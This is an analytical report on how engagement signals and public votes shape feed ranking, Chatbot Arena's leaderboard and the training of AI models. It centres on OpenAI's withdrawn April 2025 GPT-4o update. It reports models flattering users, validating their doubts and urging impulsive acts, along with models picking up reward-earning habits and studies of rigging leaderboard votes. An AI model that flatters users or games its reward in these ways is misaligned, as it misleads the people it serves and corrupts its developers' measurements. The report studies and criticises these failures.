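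In April 2019, political parties told Facebook's researchers about a similar effect. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried to attack their opponents less harshly but ended up using what worked.

Outside evidence supports only part of this. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, examined Polish parties' posts for a Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). He found that negative posts were more likely to get many shares after 2018 than before. But Civic Platform, one of the two main parties, seemed to turn more negative in 2015, after losing an election, and its rival Law and Justice became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere.

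Negative posts don't always get more engagement. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025) studied news organizations' Facebook posts in six countries and found that negative ones received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments. Those are averages for news outlets, so a party's harshest attacks could still do very well. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) finds that, of three changes to Facebook's ranking, the one in 2018 had the largest effect on the political share of people's feeds. It suggests that political posts held up because they naturally start discussions.

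### Taking the points away

Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages:

| Date | Angry | Love |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| January 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019, staff had proposed treating the emojis differently, but Facebook hesitated to value some emotions above others. One employee said "the voice of caution won out". Later research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts.

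After Facebook cut the angry face's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook changed several other weights at about the same time, so those changes may explain part of the improvement. In the example of the political insult, removing the angry face's points only lowers the score from 730 to 630, because most of the points come from comments.

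Comments were also easier to manufacture. Until the 2020 changes, a comment containing only a full stop earned a post 15 points. Facebook then stopped counting one-character comments, but employees were soon discussing posts that offered a discount code to people who commented "OK" or "Yes".

Reshares were harder to fix. Facebook gave a post extra points if it expected people further down a chain of reshares to respond to it. Removing this bonus for political and health posts in the spring of 2020 helped reduce false content. When staff proposed extending the fix, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to an internal memo, wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact" (MSI was the meaningful interactions score). Facebook had introduced the score as a proxy for time well spent, and two years later was using it to decide whether a fix was acceptable.

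### The case for cheap signals

The companies still counted clicks and likes, for good reasons. Facebook's survey of 69,000 people was large by the standards of social science, but its users pressed like 63 billion times a week. That volume lets a company learn about obscure posts and unusual tastes that no survey would cover.

The signals also predict something real. People are on average more satisfied with videos they like or share, YouTube reports, and Facebook's interaction score did bring more people back each day, at least for a time. (By early 2019 the ranking team no longer thought it an effective way to increase visits.)

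A company with many ratings from the same person can also correct for that person's habits. YouTube gives less weight to shares from someone who shares everything, including videos they rate one or two stars. An AI company could do the same with users who press thumbs up on every answer, if it can tell which ratings came from the same person. That is difficult if the company removes user IDs first, as Anthropic does with its business customers' feedback.

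In YouTube's experience, clicks, likes and surveys work well for music and entertainment, but the company lets human evaluators overrule them on subjects where a satisfied viewer may be misinformed. An AI assistant answers both questions of taste and questions of fact, sometimes in one conversation. Its developer could use thumbs feedback to decide which birthday poem is funnier and have a pharmacist judge answers about medicine doses.

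## Chatbot Arena: public votes on model answers

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The site uses these votes to rank the models. It began in 2023 as an academic project, and had just over 240,000 votes when *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described how it worked. It later became a company, was known as LMArena for a time, and has been called Arena since January 2026. By June 2026, it had more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users.

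A high rank brings a new model publicity, so AI companies have much the same reason to chase votes as the people who posted links on Digg. The companies can also train their models on the votes.

Each Chatbot Arena vote compares two answers to the same question, which avoids some of the problems with thumbs feedback. The voter also doesn't know which company's model wrote which answer.

### From choices to scores

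If Arena ranked models by the share of votes they won, a model that had mostly met weak opponents would look better than it was. It uses the Bradley-Terry model instead, with a score for each AI model, not for each answer. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain, every model has a positive strength π, and

chance that A beats B = π(A) ÷ (π(A) + π(B))

This is the earlier formula for pairs of answers, with r as the natural logarithm of π.

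Suppose model A wins 60 of its 100 votes against model B. The best-fitting strengths then have a ratio of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Arena reports scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where the gap between two models is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, so A scores about 70 points more than B.

If B also beats a third model, C, by 60 votes to 40, then A's strength is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times C's. The formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes against C (2.25 ÷ 3.25), even if voters have never compared the two. This lets Arena rank hundreds of models without testing every pair.

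The prediction can fail if visitors start asking for different things. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model removed from the site before this increase keeps a score based mostly on other languages. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the final ranking. The researchers found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 models to voters but officially listed only 47 as retired.

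Arena now publishes a fuller list. Since July 2025 it has given more weight to battles that are rare in its data, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). This weighting corrects for unequal vote counts, but it can't show how a retired model would handle today's questions.

### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which companies could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each scored, and publish only the result they liked best. They found 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, but none from academic labs. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the matter.

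Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it can be above or below the true value by chance. Any one score has about a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one score is that far off is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true value.

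The more votes each variant gets, the fewer points the best of 27 gains by luck. With 1,000 votes per variant, the fewest Arena accepts, the standard deviation of a score is about 11 points for a model facing equal opponents, so the best variant gains about 22 points by luck. With 3,000 votes per variant, it gains about 13.

Singh and colleagues' estimates are larger and inconsistent. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but their main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena put the true gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The method above gives about 14 points for 50 variants, so LMArena's figure is reasonable if the gain comes from luck alone.

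The researchers also tried it on the live site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores can still use that noise to get a higher ranking.

A better reply is that the error shrinks as votes accumulate. Suppose a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 13 points. After another 3,000 votes, from people who had no part in the selection, the error falls by half, and after 27,000 more it is down to about 1 point. But a new model gets most of its publicity at launch. Google's Gemini took first place on November 14, 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o replaced it on November 20, and a newer Gemini regained first place a day later. Singh and colleagues thought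 Google could hardly have done this without testing several variants at once.

In practice the variants also differ, so testing them helps a company find the one voters really prefer. The operators called this "a positive thing," according to The Decoder. That is true if the model voters prefer in a short comparison also serves people who use it every day.

The operators denied favoring large companies. They wrote that they had published their testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for. They had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, at least four of them for the study. Even under equal rules, a company that can afford to build 27 variants benefits more from the policy than a university lab with one.

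### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reported that the version Meta had entered on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labeled this version experimental, but many people assumed it was the same as the public one. When they tried the public model, they noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the Arena answers.

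LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the public version to the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), it described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Willison (2025), Mark Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version for the top of the leaderboard. He said the public version had no such tuning and ranked lower.

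The experimental version's score was misleading because that model wasn't publicly available. More votes would not have corrected the score, because voters did like the model's answers.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The rule protects people who read the leaderboard, but it could make things worse for people who use the models. In 2025, Meta showed Arena's voters a crowd-pleasing version of its model and released a plainer one to the public. Under the new rule, a company that wants the top spot has to release the crowd-pleasing version to everyone.

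### Length, formatting and warmth

The operators had known for some time that voters responded to style. To measure how much, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of each pair of answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation: the differences in length and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The calculation then estimates both the strength of each model and how much each feature helps an answer win.

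The length variable is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length. A 20-word difference therefore counts as 0.33 (20 ÷ 60) when the answers are 40 and 20 words long, but only 0.02 when they are 520 and 500.

In the earlier example, A led B by 70 points. Suppose A's answers are always three times as long as B's, so the length feature is (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. If a full unit of this feature is worth 100 points, as estimated from votes across the site, length accounts for 50 of A's 70 points. With the remaining 20 points, A would win only 53% of votes if the answers were equally long.

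The correction changed the real rankings substantially. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length mattered far more than any of the formatting.

But the method may also remove credit that a model deserves. Li and colleagues point out that explaining each step of a hard problem makes an answer both longer and better. Votes alone can't show how much people prefer such answers just because they are longer. The researchers hoped to run randomized trials to find out.

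Voters favor warm answers too. Arena later had an AI model label the tone of answers, and very positive ones beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, in 54% of votes, probably because some people had asked the model to insult them. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as formatting, Grok-3 and Meta's experimental Llama 4 dropped in the rankings, and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose.

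On Arena's scale, a 64% win rate equals a 100-point lead. Some of that lead may come from better models also being more cheerful, but it is large enough that a company could expect to gain from making its model warmer without making it more accurate.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) found that Arena voters' tastes differed mainly over style, such as tone, readability and formatting. Somewhat reassuringly, it also found that the quality voters perceived was strongly associated with models' results on standard tests.

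Arena seems to have made style control its default by August 2025, since it announced an exception for its search leaderboard. In July 2026 it began to check facts directly. According to Arena, its software extracted over 2 million claims from real answers and looked them up on the web. In ordinary chats, 87% of the claims were true. Answers contained about five such claims on average, so 20 answers would contain about 13 false ones.

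A model's score from votes had only a weak positive correlation with its accuracy, and most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted toward their score. Scores from votes rose over time for nearly every developer, but only OpenAI's models also became steadily more accurate. The fact-checking software can make mistakes too, and it covers only claims that it can verify online. Still, this is good evidence that voters miss many errors, and it avoids the difficulty with length, because a long answer loses nothing if its claims are true.

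Arena offers a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, but introduced it as an option that users have to switch on.

### Votes cast to move a ranking

So far the voters have been honest. Two studies from January 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the rankings, using simulations to avoid disturbing the real leaderboard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates roughly a thousand if the site has no bot protection or similar defenses. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimates hundreds, when added to about 1.7 million genuine votes on 129 models.

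Neither study shows that anyone has rigged the live site. But Amazon sellers pay for reviews of cheap gadgets, and moving up a few places in Arena's rankings could be worth far more to an AI company.

The first of these studies was a collaboration with Arena's developers, who already had bot protection, limits on voting speed, and software to detect malicious users. The researchers and developers worked on adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots. According to the researchers' analysis, these defenses make an attack substantially more expensive. The vote-rigging study tested several defenses of its own and concluded that the site needed stronger ones.

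Arena has since added filters on the votes themselves. From July 2025 it discarded conversations in which users tried to identify the model, which made up less than 4% of votes. It also limited how often the most common prompts could count, which removed around 10%. That September it began excluding voters whose voting patterns were statistically anomalous.

This last filter resembles Digg's rule against voting blocs and probably has similar weaknesses. Requiring logins makes it harder for one person to pose as many voters, but it does little to stop a company from paying a large group of people to vote.

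### The leaderboard in late 2026

Scores at the top are now very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in the main ranking for November 16 to 22, 2026, with 1,527 points. Two more Gemini models were second and third, with 1,520 and 1,513. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1,503, two points ahead of tenth place.

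By the Bradley-Terry formula, the leader would beat the tenth-placed model in about 54 of 100 votes. With scores this close, small distortions can change the ranking. The 13 points a company could gain by luck from testing 27 variants would lift the tenth-placed model to third. Since November 2025, Arena has shown the range of ranks each model could plausibly hold, so that readers can see which differences are too small to trust.

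Arena has adopted some of its critics' proposals. It now labels a privately tested model "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release. But Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each company to about three variants at a time. Under the current rules, developers can still test multiple variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw a model before testing is complete.

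Arena also has more to lose by upsetting AI companies than it did as an academic project. Since September 2025 it has sold evaluations to businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks, and by June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year. This doesn't show that it favors its customers. Outsiders can check some of its work because it has made its ranking software and part of its data public.

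For longer tasks, Arena has partly moved away from asking people what they prefer. A leaderboard launched in June 2026 ranks AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, by signs such as whether users download the finished file or express disapproval. One sign originally measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and a model that got everything right earned nothing. In September, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge.

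### Repairing a ranking and repairing a model

When Arena finds a problem with its votes, it can drop or reweight them and recalculate the ranking. In July 2026, for example, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from that month onward. Arena also didn't need new votes for style control. Someone may have chosen the wrong model before a correction, but the models themselves haven't changed.

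A model trained on the votes is harder to repair than a leaderboard score, because it learns the voters' habits. If 1% of the votes on an evenly matched model are false wins, its score rises by about 3.5 points, then falls back once Arena removes them. In training, a similar share of bad data can affect answers to all sorts of questions. *From Lists to Emojis*, a study of how formatting affects training on people's preferences, found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the data were enough to inject a significant bias. Deleting those examples after training would not undo the bias.

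Singh and colleagues tested what a developer could gain from Arena's data. They trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a set of 500 hard prompts from Arena:

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

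The model became much better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, while its exam scores fell only slightly. The experiment therefore shows a narrow gain and little sign of harm, but it didn't measure flattery or unnecessary length, the habits one would most expect a model to pick up from Arena's voters. LMArena objected that an AI judge had picked the winners, so the result might not carry over to human voters. That objection is fair, although rankings on these prompts had matched Arena's own very closely in the past.

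In July 2026, Arena introduced a reward model trained on millions of its votes. It can rank a new model in under an hour, before people have had time to vote. Arena reports that for models released after the training data ended, the reward model's rankings had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the human rankings. It therefore copies voters accurately, presumably including their mistakes. Arena labels these scores as automatic and updates them when enough human votes arrive. It also has to keep retraining the reward model, partly because people's idea of a good answer changes over time.

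In October 2026 Arena used 5 million votes to train an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, which then reached second place on Arena's own image leaderboard. The researchers combined the votes with a reward based on explicit criteria, so the model was trained for more than popularity. But the leaderboard can't show how well this combination worked, because it ranks models by the same kind of vote used in training.

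## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs data and flattery

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so much. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' thumbs ratings. It published two accounts of what went wrong, and employees later told journalists more about how the company had decided to release the update.

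### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report this example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

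More seriously, the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, OpenAI wrote afterward.

On Sunday, April 27, Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", 9to5Mac reported. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A new prompt takes effect quickly but changes a model's behavior less than training does. On Monday OpenAI therefore began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

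### OpenAI's explanation

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account on May 2, it said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", but it didn't explain what that signal was.

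A made-up example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one. The thumbs reward cuts that lead by 0.06, and another change in the same update cuts it by a further 0.06. If the model starts out giving the two answers equally often and β is 0.02, the earlier formula for the best solution gives these results:

| Changes included | Candid answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
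| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.10 | Under 1% |
| Either one alone | 0.04 | 12% |
| Both | −0.02 | 73% |

A team that tested each change separately would see somewhat more flattery and might accept it for the other benefits. Flattery becomes the usual answer only when the changes are combined.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", writing that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The best test would be to retrain the model without the thumbs reward and see how much flattery remained, but OpenAI's account includes no such result. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more firmly that the teams who examined the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their finding makes the thumbs reward a likely contributor, but it doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

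### Flattery from other sources

ChatGPT was already flattering people before the April update. Altman's apology covered "the last couple of" updates, so it included the late March version that OpenAI had just restored, which staff called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. Since OpenAI introduced the thumbs reward in the April update, that reward can't explain GG's flattery.

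Research on other models also suggests that flattery can start earlier in training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy after each training stage. They ran three tests on every copy, for giving up a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a user's opinions, and sparing a user's feelings when giving advice. After learning to imitate example answers, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after training on people's preferences. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

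These models learned from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers, so the study can't show what a reward based on millions of live users would do. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), shows that training on a reward increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general. For example, if 20% of a model's answers flatter the user but 40% of its highest-scoring answers do, training on that score will increase flattery. A model can therefore learn to flatter from example answers and then flatter far more once a reward favors it.

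The example answers may also carry habits from earlier rewards, because OpenAI takes some of these answers from existing models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such habit, explaining why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that happened to favor metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to answers generated without the Nerdy instructions, and some model-written answers that mentioned goblins ended up among the examples for later training.

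OpenAI found the cause by comparing answers to the same task with and without the creatures and checking which ones each reward scored higher. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with creatures. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too. Flattery is harder to trace because researchers can't find it by searching for one word.

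### Why the tests looked good

Before the April release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model on subjects such as math, coding and chat. It also ran safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users, and an A/B test with a small number of real users. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

None of OpenAI's required tests measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as models that mirror their users, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

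The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs up, and the test then counted thumbs up as a sign of success, among other measures such as which of two answers people chose and how much they used ChatGPT. Meta's A/B test exposed its emoji-filled twelfth version because the test measured engagement, while the reward model had predicted ratings. OpenAI's test missed much the same things as its new reward, so a good result was weak evidence that the reward was working properly.

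### A favorite called HH

Engineers had built many versions of the April update with slightly different training recipes, then kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. By then the ChatGPT team considered the rate at which people returned an important measure of success.

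Choosing the candidate model that users like most is another way of optimizing for approval. If some candidates flattered people more than others, and users liked flattery, this step would have favored a flattering model even if OpenAI had never trained on thumbs.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk with a model and judge how it behaves. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

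Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts agree that OpenAI released HH because users liked it, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". The programmer and blogger Willison thought the biggest mistake of the episode was letting tests and user data overrule the vibe checks.

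The decision is easier to understand given that a few testers had a feeling that was hard to measure, while good test scores and the choices of real users favored the release. But OpenAI would have lost little by waiting a week to look for flattery. The testers were also the only people in the process whose job was to judge the model's character rather than decide whether they enjoyed an answer.

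Two things may explain why users preferred HH in the trial and then complained so loudly. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. People could also enjoy a compliment in one answer, then tire of it after twenty more or after seeing strangers get the same praise. An A/B test that measures average reactions can miss both effects.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behavior or personality could now block a release, even when the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, take hands-on testing more seriously, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

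There is good evidence that OpenAI followed through on testing. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5 that August, reports sycophancy scores on conversations resembling real use, where lower is better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less common for paying users.

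During GPT-5's training, OpenAI had scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. This directly rewarded the model for not flattering, which the thumbs couldn't do. It also meant that OpenAI was testing GPT-5 on something very close to what it had trained the model to do. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critical review of the system card, welcomes the reduction in blatant flattery but raises the concern that such training will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The live results make it less likely that GPT-5 had only learned to pass a fixed test, but they don't rule out subtler flattery. OpenAI also didn't publish the starting rate, so a 69% fall could be from 10% of answers to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

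In October 2025, OpenAI published further tests alongside an update meant to help ChatGPT respond to people in distress. OpenAI worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*.

More recent system cards include less about flattery itself. The card for the August 2026 update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), has results on emotional reliance and mental health but no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for it privately. OpenAI says in the announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), that the model offers "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful".

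Simulated tests and live experiments also conflicted for the August 2026 release. In difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released the model anyway because live experiments hadn't shown an increase in bad responses, and it promised to investigate the difference. This is more defensible than releasing HH, since these experiments looked for harmful responses and not just popular ones. Still, OpenAI had promised to be more cautious about reassuring live results, and it again let them outweigh a warning.

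Outsiders can't easily check the promise to block bad releases, because a company seldom announces a model it decided against.

### The people who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had deliberately made the new model less agreeable, and many people found it cold. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Like Digg's users in 2010, they objected to losing a product they were used to, but OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Altman told reporters that the company had "definitely screwed some things up".

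One user wrote that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend and companion". Other subscribers told OpenAI that they needed more time to move creative work to another model, or that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Preferring warmth is reasonable. An assistant can be warm without being dishonest, for example by kindly telling somebody that a business plan won't work. But a thumbs up doesn't record whether the user was rewarding the kindness or the advice. Training on such ratings can strengthen both warmth and flattery, and removing the flattery may also remove some of the warmth.

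There were also serious reasons to withdraw GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. HH was available for only about five days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases. OpenAI has said it isn't yet clear how far chatbots cause such crises, or whether the people affected would have become ill anyway.

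A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gives another reason not to treat frequent use as proof of benefit. The researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though people who were already lonely or distressed may have used it more. In either case, a company that treats every return visit as a success would count these people among its most satisfied users.

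OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published three days before GPT-5, said the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was working to measure long-term usefulness. It said OpenAI still tracked whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. HH had done well on daily returns too, so this measure would not have prevented the April release.

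GPT-4o stayed available to subscribers until February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, that would be about 800,000 people. More people might have liked GPT-4o than chose it, because users had to pay for access and then select it. OpenAI said their feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was.

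Letting users adjust the assistant's warmth addresses this disagreement better than giving everyone the same personality, since people who dislike enthusiasm can turn it down. But people vulnerable to flattery may be the most likely to choose a warmer setting.

### "Better use of user signals"

By October 2025 OpenAI was worried about losing users to competitors. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with people and declared a "Code Orange", the Times reported. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

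On December 1 Altman went further and declared a "code red", which put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Low's *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that quotes the memo. Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and wrote that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena", the leaderboard now called Arena.

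The article also describes a form of training that OpenAI hadn't mentioned in its accounts of the April update. ChatGPT showed people two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices, a method staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on user signals did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. Someone who worked on the model described the increase in ChatGPT's daily users as "like a 'wow' bump".

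Users can still choose flattery when they compare two answers, and Arena's voters often do. A high rank there couldn't show that OpenAI's training was sound, because thumbs ratings and Arena votes are both quick choices.

LUPO also complicates the explanation for April. If OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on people's choices, GG may have learned some of its flattery from users before the thumbs reward was added. According to the article, engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The article doesn't give the signals' weight in any version, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from paired choices and how much from thumbs.

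OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced this feedback with expert review and safety systems. Altman's request for better use of user signals doesn't contradict that, since it could mean discarding misleading ratings as well as giving ratings more weight. But he made the request in a memo about competition and tied it to a popularity ranking, which would have made it harder for staff to argue for giving user signals less weight.

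### What OpenAI does with feedback now

OpenAI may still train on rated conversations, but it hasn't published how much thumbs count toward the rewards for its current models. It has also used users' reactions to train GPT-5's router, the component that decided whether to send a question to the fast model or the reasoning model. The training signals included how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

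OpenAI now uses some user feedback to find mistakes. For GPT-5.6, it collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error and used them to test the new models. Another model, with access to the web, checked the claims in each new answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on this set than GPT-5.5 Instant. The user's flag identifies a possible error but doesn't determine whether the new answer is right, so a model can't improve its score by pleasing the user. The method misses errors that nobody noticed, including false statements that users were pleased to hear.

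On June 12, 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Regulators may learn more from these records about how much weight OpenAI gave user feedback.

Users still disagree about how much ChatGPT flatters them. For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a reporter heard from people who thought it was as bad as ever, then tried five ways to draw flattery from it and ended up with a better impression. Five attempts are too few to settle the question for a product with a billion weekly users. A regular sycophancy score in OpenAI's system cards, measured the same way each time, would be more useful.

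## Meta AI and Cursor: two products trained on their users' reactions

OpenAI hasn't published how much weight it gave users' thumbs ratings, but two other companies have described their training on users' reactions in more detail. Meta trained versions of its Meta AI chatbot to earn more hearts. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, keeps updating a coding agent based on how programmers respond to its work. Both companies got more of the reactions they wanted, but also found their models earning reward in unintended ways.

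### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to react with a heart. Han and colleagues chose this reaction because it is clearly positive, common enough to train on, and more closely tied to retention than a thumbs up. They counted new users as retained if they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After controlling for how many prompts and image requests people sent on their first day, they found that a heart ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of retention. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio went with 5% higher odds, and the same increase in the thumbs-down ratio went with 7% lower odds.

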